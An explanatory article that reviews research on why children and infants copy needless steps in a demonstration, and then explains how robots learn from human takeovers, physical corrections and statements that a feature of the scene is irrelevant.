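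Showing children the efficient method is less reliable when they have already learned the needless steps. In experiments Hoehl published with other colleagues in 2014, a friendly adult taught five-year-olds a method with needless steps, and a second adult then showed them the efficient one. The children dropped the needless steps if the second adult had also played with them and spoke to them during the demonstration. If the second adult was a stranger who ignored them, they kept the steps, even though they were alone with the box and had just seen it opened without those steps. Getting children to drop needless steps they have been taught therefore seems to require more than evidence that the steps are unnecessary.

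A child who leaves out a needless step may have forgotten it rather than judged it needless, so researchers have to be careful when interpreting omissions. Speidel (2020) describes an experiment in which children copied a sequence either at once or after a delay. After the delay, they were more likely to leave out the irrelevant action least connected with the goal than the necessary action most connected with it.

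### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why children copy needless steps, and Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) group them into classes. The four most important ones make different predictions:

| Explanation | What the child thinks or wants | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken causal belief | The step helps to produce the result | Copying stops when the step clearly cannot work |
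| Copy first, refine later | The step may matter, so it is safer to keep it for now | Copying declines as the child learns about the object |
| Affiliation | Acting like the adult brings them closer | Copying depends on the adult's presence and behavior |
| Norm | This is how one ought to do it | The child expects others to do it too, and objects if they do not |

*Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls the first of these the causal confusion account. The term fits its engineering meaning, although the child and the driving program make different mistakes. The program uses the brake light as a cue for when to brake, whereas the child would be wrong about what opens the box.

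The second explanation does not require a false belief. Suppose that a tap on the lid takes two seconds, and that leaving out a necessary step would waste a minute of failed attempts. Copying the tap then saves time on average if the chance that it is necessary is greater than 2/60, or one in thirty. A three-year-old used to remote controls and childproof caps might reasonably put the chance higher than that, even for a tap that seems to do nothing.

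### Do children think the needless step works?

The Igloo results favor an explanation based on children's beliefs about causes. A child who only wanted to be like the experimenter, or to follow his rules, could have copied the action on the separate half as well. Children also copy actions on the reward's container more often than actions elsewhere, such as clapping. Marsh (2019) adds that overimitation increases when it is harder to see how the task works.

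Using one tool for both needless and useful steps may add to children's confusion. In Horner and Whiten's task, the stick that went into the useless hole also pulled out the reward, so a child might have inferred that everything done with the stick was useful. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* compared demonstrations that used one tool for both kinds of action with demonstrations that used separate tools. As the title indicates, a tool's usefulness in one step increases copying of the needless one. This is consistent with children mistakenly believing that the needless step helps, or being unsure and copying it to be safe.

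But children also copy steps they do not believe in. In 2011 Kenward and colleagues asked five-year-olds whether they would perform a needless action they had just seen, and why. Many said they would but did not know why, though they could explain the necessary action well. This suggests they did not firmly believe the needless step worked, though they may have believed more than they could put into words.

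In other experiments, children copied the needless action at high rates even when the adult performed it after achieving the goal, or when there was no goal. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects that required almost no causal reasoning. The children often copied the needless action, and those who did were more likely to rate it as silly afterward.

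Copying in that study also increased with age. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. If the main cause were a poor understanding of how objects work, the older participants should have copied less.

### Copying first and refining later

The children's behavior partly supports this explanation. In a 2013 study by Wood, Kendal and Flynn, five-year-olds who had explored a reward box on their own were later less likely to copy needless actions than those who had first watched a puppet open it. But *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation* (Marin, Richert and Fong, 2026) cites considerable evidence that exploring an object or being familiar with it does not eliminate overimitation.

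The race against the orangutan is harder to explain in this way. When a needless step makes the child lose the race, copying it to be safe has a clear downside. The child has also had several chances to find out whether the box opens without the step, and a child who was still refining her method would have had a good reason to try skipping it.

### Pleasing the person who showed the step

What children copy sometimes depends on which adult is present. In a 2011 study by Nielsen and Blank, two adults opened a box, one with needless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the box to the child. The children copied the needless steps only if the adult who had used them stayed. All the children had seen the box open without those steps, so a wish to affiliate with the adult explains the difference better than a mistaken belief that the steps were needed.

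The comparison of live and filmed demonstrators only partly supports the affiliation account, which holds that children copy to build a relationship with the demonstrator. Marsh and colleagues found that older children copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video, as the account predicts. But they also copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact, which the account does not easily explain.

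People also copy strangers who take no notice of them. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor approached, a team member posing as another visitor took a reward out of the box using both necessary and needless actions. The real visitors did not know they were in an experiment, and nobody taught them or pressured them to copy. Most of the children and most of the adults still reproduced every needless action.

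*Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition* found that adults overimitated in the laboratory too, even under time pressure with money at stake. Fewer than half did so when they believed the demonstrator was a fellow participant. This seems to conflict with the results from the zoo, where the demonstrator also appeared to be an ordinary visitor. The results may differ because the stranger at the zoo, who walked up to the box and got a reward, seemed to know how it worked, while a fellow participant would presumably be as new to the task as the observer.

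### Telling a puppet that it did it wrong

Only the norm account predicts that children will expect everyone to perform the needless step, because they believe it is part of the right way to open the box. Experimenters test this with a puppet that gets the reward but leaves out the step. Hoehl and colleagues report that children often criticize the puppet without prompting, sometimes after it has succeeded, and say that what it did was wrong.

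A mistaken belief that the step is needed cannot easily explain why children criticize a puppet for skipping it, since the puppet has just opened the box without it. A wish to be close to the adult does not explain the criticism well either, because the child would also have to assume that the adult wants everyone to use her method and that it is the child's job to make sure they do. Those assumptions are already close to a belief in a norm.

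The children's criticism also depends on how they understand the activity. Suppose an adult performs a needless action A, then a necessary action B, to produce an effect E. A child may think the activity is producing E, in which case any method that works is acceptable. Or she may think it is doing A and then B to get E, in which case a person who skips A has not done it properly. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy proposed this analysis and tested it in several studies. Their 2015 study showed that children can hold both interpretations of a single demonstration and choose between them according to the situation.

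Children copy more needless steps, and criticize the puppet more, when the adult presents the sequence as an established activity with a name than when she presents it as a way to get a result. In a 2016 experiment, children copied the needless action less when it destroyed something valuable that belonged to the experimenter, and their criticism of the puppet changed too. They apparently weighed the rule against the harm, which they would not do if they copied automatically.

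The norm account does not easily explain the Igloo result, in which children dropped the action on the separate half. Part of the reason may be the training, in which the experimenter had just used eight containers to teach the children that he sometimes did silly things. This would have discouraged them from seeing a rule in an obviously pointless action. He also left them alone. In other studies, in which the adult stayed in the room or used words that suggested a rule, children did copy actions that had no physical connection with the reward.

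### When several people disagree

A child who sees more than one demonstrator can compare their actions. An action that everyone performs may be part of the method, while one that only one person performs may be a personal habit. Hoehl and colleagues cite several studies in which children copied more faithfully after seeing several people act the same way. This fits the norm account, because people who follow a convention usually all do the same thing. It also fits a causal explanation, because several people are less likely than one to perform the same useless step.

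Haun (2012) tested the effect of the number of demonstrators separately from the number of demonstrations. Sixteen two-year-olds, 15 chimpanzees and 12 orangutans watched four familiar members of their own species drop balls into a box with three colored sections. Three of the four each dropped one ball into the same section, while the fourth dropped three balls into another, so both sections received three balls. The children and the chimpanzees tended to choose the section the majority had used, but the orangutans did not.

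Following the majority therefore isn't unique to humans. But both sections gave a reward, so the experiment shows whom the learners copied but doesn't test whether they would copy a useless step. In Nielsen and Blank's study, one adult used needless steps and the other did not, so there was no majority, and the children copied whichever adult was still there.

Children can also combine what they see people do with what they know about objects. In *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues showed 39 children and 21 capuchin monkeys two actions followed by a reward. The children used both kinds of information to decide which actions to copy, but the monkeys did not. This supports the idea that children overimitate because they weigh several kinds of evidence, and that their judgment goes wrong mainly when an experimenter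 has the adult do something pointless.

### The verdict in 2019 and since

Hoehl and colleagues conclude that no single explanation accounts for overimitation. In their view, how much a child copies depends mainly on whether the situation leads her to focus on learning how the object works and on how strongly she wants to act as the adult did. They describe overimitation as flexible and normally useful, although it looks irrational in a laboratory. Their account fits the evidence better than the claim of Lyons and colleagues that mistaken beliefs about causes are the true source of overimitation. Such beliefs probably play a part when the object is new and the needless step involves touching it.

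They also suspect that experiments overstate how often children copy in daily life. A child in a study may want to show that she was paying attention, and a new toy in a playful setting encourages her to look for the rules of a game. The zoo results show that the effect also occurs outside such settings, but not how common it is when nobody has designed a demonstration with useless steps.

In the newest assessment, Marin and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that differences in method make it hard to draw general conclusions from the studies as a group. Many studies record only whether a child performed the needless action at all. That measure would not distinguish a child who twisted a useless pin once from the three-year-old mentioned in *The direct perception hypothesis*, who twisted one 161 times after a demonstration. Researchers also rarely report how long the experimenter played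 with the child beforehand or how they answered the child's questions, and either could affect how much the child copied.

It is also uncertain how far the findings apply across cultures. *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman children and the origins of human cultural cognition* found similar copying among children from a large industrialized city and from remote communities in southern Africa, and suggested that it may be universal. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, objected that every non-Western group studied until then had a long history of contact with Western cultures, so they extended the research to hunter-gatherers and farmers in the Congo Basin.

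### When leaving out a step is the mistake

In most of these experiments, the efficient method counts as correct and any extra step as an error. This makes sense if the goal is to get a turtle out of a box. But children also have to learn conventions, such as clinking glasses, where leaving out a step that has no physical effect can be the error. *Imitation and innovation* suggests that copying may be a way to learn a group's social conventions as well as its practical skills.

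Marin and colleagues give the example of prayer, which may require a set number of repetitions and a purification beforehand. They also mention a kettle that must stand in an exact spot and face a particular way. Under most coding schemes, a child who put the kettle anywhere on the table would get full marks.

Children seem to treat an action with no physical purpose as a possible convention. In a 2014 study by Watson-Jones and colleagues, some preschoolers saw a sequence of actions that changed the objects, and others saw one that left the objects as they started. The children copied the second kind of sequence more faithfully. An engineer who removes every input or action that doesn't affect the result would remove that kind first.

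Lyons and colleagues' training could not teach children to recognize a convention, because they asked whether the experimenter "had to" tap the jar to get the dinosaur, as if getting the dinosaur were the only goal. To know whether a needless step belongs to the task, a child also needs to know whether the adult is showing her how to open a box or how people in her community open it. The adult can tell her, but *The effect of verbal instruction vs modelling on transmission fidelity* found that language led children to overimitate, and so to preserve behavior whose function they did not understand.

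## Infants who copy some odd actions and not others

An infant of 14 months cannot follow an explanation of which steps matter, but may be able to understand why an adult did something odd. The best-known test of this builds on a 1988 study by Meltzoff, in which an adult bent forward and switched on a light with the forehead. A week later, two-thirds of the infants who had watched did the same, though using a hand would have been easier. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, asked why the infants used their foreheads.

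### The lamp and the blanket

Gergely and colleagues repeated Meltzoff's experiment with 27 infants, except that the adult first said she was cold and asked for a blanket. For 13 infants, she hung it loosely over her shoulders and left her hands free. For the other 14, she wrapped it around herself and held it closed with both hands. In both conditions she then lit the lamp three times with her forehead.

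When the infants got the lamp a week later, 9 of the 13 who had seen free hands (69%) copied the head touch, compared with 3 of the 14 who had seen occupied hands (21%). These percentages come from the 2002 *Nature* paper that made the experiment famous. The 2001 version gives 75% and 27%, which do not match its group sizes.

The researchers propose that infants expect people to reach their goals in the most efficient way available. If an adult uses her head when her hands are free, infants infer that she must have a reason, so using the head may have some advantage worth trying. If she is holding a blanket, that explains the odd action, and infants with free hands have no reason to copy it. Developers who fine-tune language models try something similar when they add a prompt instruction that accounts for an unwanted trait.

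Gergely and colleagues made this argument in words, but a small calculation shows how it works. Suppose an infant thinks there is a 10% chance that the head works better than the hand. An adult with free hands would use her head 90% of the time if it did, and 5% of the time if it did not. Once she uses it, the chance rises to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%.

An adult with occupied hands would use her head 90% of the time in either case, so the chance stays at 10%.

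Earlier experiments had suggested that infants form such expectations. Nine- and 12-month-olds repeatedly watched a small circle on a screen jump over an obstacle to reach a larger one. After the obstacle disappeared, they looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it took the direct route, as if the needless jump surprised them. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely calls this way of interpreting actions the teleological stance. He describes it as non-mentalistic, meaning it does not require infants to think about what the adult believes.

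Gergely and colleagues doubted that infants left out the head touch because they had forgotten it, since six of the 11 who did not copy the adult with the blanket pointed at her, often smiling or giggling. But infants might also point at someone they recognize without remembering what she did.

Every infant used a hand on the lamp at least once, and nine of the 12 who copied the head touch had already lit the lamp by hand. It is harder to explain why these nine then tried the more awkward method.

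### Two simpler explanations

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the strange sight of a woman wrapped up to the neck in a blanket distracted the infants from what she did with her head. They first reproduced the original result, that fewer infants copied her when her hands were unavailable than when they were free. For another 15 infants, she put on the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and kicked a ball to them instead of throwing it. These infants had the most evidence that her hands were unavailable, so few of them should have copied her if the original account was right. But 11 of the 15 did, about the same proportion as when her hands were free.

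In a fourth condition, the adult's hands were free but she placed two red smiley faces on the table. Eight of 15 infants copied her, fewer than without the smileys, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* (2012), a press release about the study, nevertheless describes the drop as considerable. The familiar blanket condition is much stronger evidence.

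If Beisert and colleagues are right, infants left out the head touch because they had failed to take it in, not because they had judged it incidental. Other researchers have reported similar selective copying in human-raised chimpanzees and in dogs, and Beisert and colleagues suggest that distraction may explain those results too.

Paulus and three colleagues, including Bekkering, a co-author of the original lamp experiment, proposed the other simple explanation in 2011. They suggested that watching an action activates the observer's own program for that movement if the action matches the program closely enough, a process called motor resonance. Infants who touch the lamp with their heads put their hands on the table for balance. The adult had her hands on the table only when they were free, so only that demonstration closely matched the infants' own movement.

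*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes how Paulus's group tested this. In one condition, the adult rested her hands on the table with a ball in each. Her hands were occupied but in the right position, and many infants copied her. When she held her empty hands in the air, few did. Both results fit motor resonance better than the idea that infants reason about whether the adult's hands are free. Distraction could also explain them, since raised hands look odd, whereas the infants had already watched the adult play with the balls.

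Paulus's group also fastened the blanket with a large button, which left the adult's hands free but hidden. Few infants copied her. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) object that infants may not understand buttons and may have thought her hands were occupied. In another condition, the adult failed to light the lamp by hand and then succeeded with her head. Few infants copied this either, but they received a switched-off lamp and may have thought it was broken.

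### When the adult speaks to the infant

*Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely, 2013) criticizes the explanation that Király and Gergely had earlier given for their lamp experiment. It argues that the explanation could not be refuted, because it counted both copying and not copying as evidence that infants expect efficiency. It also argues that the explanation did not show why infants copied an awkward action when they could use their hands.

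In their new account, infants infer that the adult is about to show them something worth learning because she makes eye contact, calls them by name and speaks in a tone reserved for children. If her hands are occupied, they learn that touching the lamp turns it on. If her hands are free, nothing explains why she used her head, so they also learn that one ought to touch the lamp with the head. This would explain why they used both methods, the hand to turn on the lamp and the head to touch it as one ought to.

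To test this, Király and colleagues had the adult ignore half of the infants. She walked in without looking at them, sounded a buzzer to attract their attention and lit the lamp with her head while they played with a parent. A hidden light signalled when they were watching. The infants she had addressed showed the original pattern, copying her more when her hands were free. Among those she had ignored, this difference was not significant. Both groups watched her for about the same length of time.

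However, equal looking times don't rule out distraction. *The Relation Between Goal-Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation* (2025) cites three studies in which the time infants spent looking at an action did not correlate with whether they imitated it. The ignored infants also watched from about two meters away, twice as far as the others, and had a parent to play with.

A second experiment tested whether infants copied the adult to please her. She was friendly and had her hands free during the demonstration. A week later, nine of 13 infants copied the head touch when she was in the room, and nine of 18 did so when she was away. The difference was not significant, though the groups were small. Infants rarely copied the action when it had no result. When the adult stopped two centimeters short of the lamp and it stayed dark, only one of 14 infants copied her.

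The infants' movements are hard to explain by motor resonance. Of the 28 who copied the head touch in the first experiment, only three began with the forehead. Ten used the mouth, four the nose and three a cheek, while eight just brought their heads close to the lamp. They seem to have learned to use their heads and worked out the movement for themselves.

### How the question stands

Heimann and colleagues tried the experiment with 30 infants in a laboratory and 33 at home or in day care. The infants did the head touch far more often than children who had not seen it, but the blanket made no difference.

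| Experiment | Copied, hands free | Copied, hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Beisert and colleagues | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, familiar blanket | not tested | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Király and colleagues, adult speaks to infant | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Király and colleagues, adult ignores infant | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
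| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in Heimann and colleagues' study runs from about −25 to +25 percentage points, which excludes a gap as large as the original 48 points but not a modest one. The adult in their study did not shiver or say she was cold, so infants may not have understood why she wrapped herself up. This can't fully explain the result, because Paulus's group also left out the pretense of being cold and still found a difference.

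*Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) supports the original idea with an experiment that used no lamp or blanket. An adult made a toy dog jump into a house through the chimney, and infants then had two attempts of their own, always with the door open. When the door had also been open during the demonstration, 13 of 16 infants used the chimney at least once. When it had been closed, so that the dog had no other way in, 7 of 16 did. The dog and the adult moved in the same way in both conditions, so neither posture nor a strange outfit can explain the difference. However, the difference came mainly from the second attempt and was not significant on the first.

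None of the explanations fits all the results. Motor resonance doesn't explain why infants copied the adult in the familiar blanket, and distraction by the blanket doesn't explain the chimney result. The familiar blanket result also conflicts with the account from Király and colleagues, who still assume that infants ignore the head touch when the adult had no better option. Infants may well explain some odd actions away, but the lamp experiment can't show that they do.

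### "There!" and "Woops!"

An adult can also signal directly whether an action was intentional. In Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello's *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions* (1998), 20 infants watched an adult perform two-step actions that made something interesting happen. She said "There!" after some actions, as if she had meant to do them, and "Woops!" after others, as if they were accidents. The infants copied almost twice as many of the intentional actions as the accidental ones.

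The word applies to one step, so the infant doesn't need to see a second demonstration without that step or work out what constrained the adult. The infants still copied some of the "accidents", though. They may also have responded to the tone of voice without understanding what the adult had intended, since a pleased "There!" could make an action more attractive.

*The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a 2021 set of tests for young children, includes a version of this task. The tester flaps the top of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a purple button and says "There!" The box opens to show a fish. A child scores a point for pressing the button without flapping the top. Pressing the button is also the tester's last action before the box opens, so a child could pass by copying only that action.

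Movement can also mark a step. Caregivers often exaggerate parts of an action when they show it to an infant, which researchers call motionese. *Moving higher and higher* (2017) describes work by Nagai and Rohlfing, who used a computer model that picks out striking colors, shapes and movements. They found that motionese could help a robot determine what to imitate even without information about the task or its goal, though the model would presumably also pick out a striking blanket.

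### Comparing several demonstrations

A learner can also compare several demonstrations, as with the cook who only sometimes wipes her hands. In the model that Buchsbaum and colleagues built for preschool children, if an adult performs A, B and C and a toy plays music, the possible causes are the sequence ABC and its endings, BC and C. Before any demonstration, the model gives a sequence of n actions this probability of being a cause:

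1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q) × e^(−β(n − 2)))

A small q means the child expects few causes, and a positive β means the child expects adults not to waste movements. The values that best fit the children's behavior were q = 0.1 and β = 1.4. These give a three-step sequence a probability of 0.31, a two-step sequence 0.10 and a single action 0.03.

This example rounds the first two values to 0.3 and 0.1 and assumes the child already knows that C alone does nothing. The question is whether B and C are enough.

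1. ABC plays music. Either BC is a cause, which has a probability of 0.1, or it is not and ABC is, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The chance that B and C are enough is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.27), or 27%. The child should think that all three steps are probably needed.
2. DBC plays music too. If B and C are not enough, ABC and DBC must both be causes, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. The chance that B and C are enough rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.081), or 55%.
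3. EBC also plays music. The alternative now needs three separate causes, with a probability of 0.0243, and the chance that B and C are enough reaches 80%.

A child who is 80% sure may still perform a longer sequence, because longer sequences also work. The model samples at random from the sequences that are causes under each hypothesis, weighting each hypothesis by its probability. In this example, it produces just B and C 51% of the time.

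### When the demonstrator knows the answer

So far the model assumes that the adult picks sequences without knowing which ones work. A teacher who knows that B and C are enough would have little reason to add another step. Buchsbaum and colleagues express this by assuming that a teacher tends to choose demonstrations that lead the learner to the right hypothesis:

P(teacher shows a | h) ∝ P(learner believes h | a and its result)

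Here a is the sequence shown and h is the true hypothesis.

For simplicity, suppose that a teacher who knows B and C are enough adds a needless first step one time in three, and that a teacher who knows the first step matters always includes it. Each three-step demonstration then multiplies the weight of "B and C are enough" by 1/3. After ABC, the weights are 0.033 and 0.27, so the chance is 11%.

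| Sequences that played music | Chance that B and C are enough, adult doesn't know | Chance that B and C are enough, adult is a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 27% | 11% |
| ABC, DBC | 55% | 12% |
| ABC, DBC, EBC | 80% | 13% |

With the teacher, the belief that all three steps are needed hardly changes. Each new first step is still evidence against it, but the teacher's decision to include another first step is almost equally strong evidence for it.

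Buchsbaum and colleagues tested these predictions with 108 children, most of them aged three to five. The adult showed each child five three-step sequences, twice each, while a hidden remote control played the music. For three groups she said that she did not know how the toy worked. For the fourth she said that she would show the child how it worked. Each group had 27 children, and the researchers recorded what they did on their first turn:

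| Demonstration | A whole sequence that had worked | Only B and C | Only C | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult doesn't know; only ABC works | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Adult doesn't know; sequences ending in BC work | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Adult doesn't know; all sequences work, and all end in C | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Adult is a teacher; sequences ending in BC work | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Seven children in the second group performed B and C alone, although nobody had shown them that shorter sequence. No child did so after seeing the teacher perform the same actions with the same results. The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93 for the first three groups and 0.99 for the teacher group, using the same values of q and β.

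These predictions are about groups, and each child gave only one response, so the results don't show whether individual children weigh probabilities or different children settle on different rules. Nearly half of the children with the teacher did something other than copy a successful sequence. A child who performed all three steps for the teacher may have thought they were necessary, or just that the teacher wanted it done that way.

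Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) describe a more general trade-off in which teaching helps children learn the intended material quickly but limits the hypotheses they consider. A teacher who adds a first step out of habit could therefore mislead a trusting child more than a beginner who is openly guessing.

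## People who correct a robot and say what matters

A teacher who only gives demonstrations can't see what the learner has made of them, so an accidental habit may go uncorrected. Watching the learner attempt the task gives the teacher a chance to step in. With a robot, a person can take over the controls, push the arm onto another path, or say that some feature of the scene should not matter. These corrections give the robot different information:

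| Correction | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over the controls | The right action in a situation the robot got into | Why that action was right |
| Pushing the arm | How the path should change | Which of the changes the person meant |
| Saying what is irrelevant | Which feature to ignore | What the robot should do instead |

### Taking over the controls

In a takeover, the operator does more than the expert in DAgger, steering the robot out of trouble while it works. Guo and colleagues trained their small correction module on takeovers, during which the large model keeps computing the actions it would have taken.

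Their proof that a module with the large model's action as an input is back to behavioral cloning rests on one equation. Let b be the large model's action, h the operator's and c the module's correction. The robot performs b + c, the module's target is h − b, and its error is

c − (h − b) = (b + c) − h.

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that tries to match the operator's whole action. If the module receives b, subtracting b turns each rule for the whole action into exactly one rule for the correction. The two training problems therefore have matching solutions and the same lowest error.

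Suppose the large model would move the gripper 12 millimeters to the right and the operator moves it 10. The module's target is the difference, −2. If the module receives the 12, it can reverse its sign and try to work out the 10 from the camera images, although the much larger model has just failed at that. Withholding the 12 makes it harder to cancel, so the module has to find something in the scene that calls for a shift of 2 millimeters to the left.

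The theorem doesn't determine which solution training will find, and a module with the extra input could in principle learn the small shift too. The evidence that it doesn't in practice comes from the experiments. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of runs. Adding the correction module raised this to 95.0%, but a module that also received the large model's action lowered it to 40.0%. In many of the failed runs, the gripper hovered over the target and made small back-and-forth movements until time ran out.

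The module does receive the length of the large model's intended step, but not its direction.

On a real robot, Guo and colleagues compared several ways of using two hours of human work. The large model was π0.5, which they had already trained on five hours of demonstrations. Each method had ten attempts at each kind of plug:

| Method | USB | Two-pin | Three-pin | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10.0% |
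| π0.5 retrained with the takeovers added | 10% | 10% | 40% | 20.0% |
| Reinforcement learning from two hours of demonstrations | 0% | 10% | 0% | 3.3% |
| π0.5 with the correction module | 40% | 50% | 70% | 53.3% |

The module succeeded in 16 of 30 attempts (53.3%), compared with 6 for retraining. That is a clear advantage, though 30 attempts are too few to show precisely how large it is. The module also improved while the operator was still making corrections, whereas retraining can't start until the operator has finished.

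### Habits in the corrections

A takeover is also a demonstration, so it has incidental features of its own. Guo and colleagues noticed that operators often moved the robot in smaller steps than the large model would have, especially near the target. They attribute this slowness to the difficulty of remote control, not to the task, but a module that copies the operator's actions learns it along with the path.

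They therefore keep the operator's path but use the large model's step length. If the operator advances 2 millimeters per step and the large model predicts a step of 5, the target becomes the point 5 millimeters further along the operator's path. When they left out this adjustment in the pad task, success fell from 95.0% to 77.5%. The engineer has to know that the pace is incidental, though. If an operator slowed down because a plug was fragile, the same adjustment would remove an intentional slowdown.

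If the operator does not step in, the training program treats the robot's action as acceptable and uses the module's own output as the training target, even when the operator has overlooked an error.

Takeovers can also help a model that engineers cannot fine-tune. After an operator took over from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Guo and colleagues had a program add the robot's positions at the start and end of the takeover to the model's next prompt. Two or three takeovers at the same failure often made that failure rare. In one simulated task, putting a mug into a microwave, the success rate rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. Because the prompt includes only these two positions, it omits the operator's pace, but it also omits the detail needed for fine, continuous movements.

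### A push that changes two things

Someone standing next to a robot can correct it without any controls. Most robots that work near people yield to a push and then return to their planned path, as if the push had been an accident. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat it as evidence of what the person wants. Their robot gives each path a score, which is a weighted sum of features such as the length of the path and the height of a cup above the table. It learns the weights as follows:

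1. The robot plans the path with the highest score under its current weights.
2. When a person pushes the arm, the program bends the planned path smoothly at that point and keeps its ends fixed. The bent path is its estimate of what the person wanted.
3. The program compares the features of the two paths and updates the weights.
4. The robot plans a new path with the new weights and carries on with the task.

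The simplest update changes every weight in proportion to the difference in its feature:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of bent path − features of planned path),

where α sets the size of the change. In a study with ten people, this robot needed less force and less of their time than one that returned to its planned path. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well the robots understood them at 5.1 and 1.7.

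But this update assumes the person meant every change. Someone who pulls a robot's hand down to bring a cup closer to the table may tilt the cup by accident. In 2018, Bajcsy, Losey and two colleagues proposed learning one feature at a time. The program puts the features on a common scale, finds the one the correction changed most, and updates only that feature's weight.

Suppose that a robot scores paths on how close the cup is to the table and how upright it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with a weight of 0 for closeness and 1 for uprightness. The person is happy with the weight for uprightness but wants the cup lower. Each push raises closeness by 0.4 and, by accident, lowers uprightness by 0.2. With α at 1, three such pushes have these effects:

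| | Weight for closeness | Weight for uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pushes | 0 | 1 |
| After updating both weights | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| After updating one weight at a time | 1.2 | 1 |

The robot then chooses between a path with the cup level (closeness 0.6, uprightness 1) and a lower path with the cup tilted (closeness 0.9, uprightness 0.6). After updating both weights, it scores the level path 1.12 and the tilted path 1.32, so it spills the coffee. After updating one weight at a time, it scores the level path 1.72 and the tilted path 1.68, so it keeps the cup level.

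The rule fails if the unintended change is larger than the intended one. If a push is meant to raise closeness but raises it by 0.1 and accidentally lowers uprightness by 0.2, the robot learns only from the change in uprightness.

Losey and colleagues first tested the two updates with simulated people. When the pushes were perfect, the updates worked equally well. A clumsier simulated person wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it toward their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. Much of the extra effort went into undoing what the robot had learned by accident.

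The results with 12 real people were mixed. When the robot carried the cup both too high and at the wrong angle, updating one weight at a time led to more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, this method was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at correcting the height. In both tasks, it made fewer updates in the wrong direction but did not significantly reduce the time or force people needed. Participants thought the robot was less likely to learn the wrong thing with this method, but they knew which update it was using, which may have influenced their ratings.

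A robot can also misread a push if it has no feature for what the person cares about. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) gives the example of a robot carrying coffee over a laptop. A robot with a feature for distance to objects can interpret a push to the side correctly and keep away from the laptop afterward. Without that feature, it can explain the push only by changing the weights of features it does have. Updating one weight at a time doesn't fix this, because none of those features represents what the person cares about.

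### Asking whether a feature should matter

A person who tells a robot which features are irrelevant avoids the unintended effects of correcting it with a push, but has to know which features those are. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) describes a household robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs. Its owner asks for a glass mug and the robot crashes. The owner could tell it that the material doesn't matter, but can't tell from the crash alone whether the cause was the material, the coffee table or the position of the mug.

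In a pilot study with a simulated robot arm, five people tried to select the features that mattered for each task. None did better than chance. Two selected too many because they were unsure what might affect the robot. When the task was to put a flower on a pan, for example, they included the colors as well as the shapes. The other three selected too few. For "put the object on the blue pan", they selected the target's color but not its shape, because they did not imagine that the target could be anything other than a pan.

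The method of Peng and colleagues therefore looks for the likely cause before asking the user about it:

1. The robot attempts the task. If the user says that it failed, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene.
2. An image editor changes features of the scene, for example by replacing the glass mug with a ceramic one. The program runs the robot's policy in each edited scene.
3. The program looks for the smallest edit that brings the policy's actions close to the user's at every time step. The result is a counterfactual, a scene in which the robot would have succeeded.
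4. The user compares the failed run with the successful one and says whether the changed feature should matter for the task.
5. If it should not, the program makes copies of the user's demonstration that show other versions of the feature, such as other materials, but keep the actions the same.
6. The program fine-tunes the policy on the demonstration and its copies. If the robot still fails, the process starts again.

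If the user says the feature does matter, the program makes no copies and fine-tunes the policy on the single demonstration. An owner who considers the glass object a cup, not a mug, would want this, because the robot should not treat it like the ceramic mugs.

The copies save the user a lot of work. One of the test environments has 81 colors and 29 shapes, so if color is irrelevant, one demonstration can provide an example for each of the 81 colors. If shape is also irrelevant, it can provide 2,349 examples. In the lamp panel example, each copy shows the expert still pulling the lever with one lamp off, but the user answers only one question.

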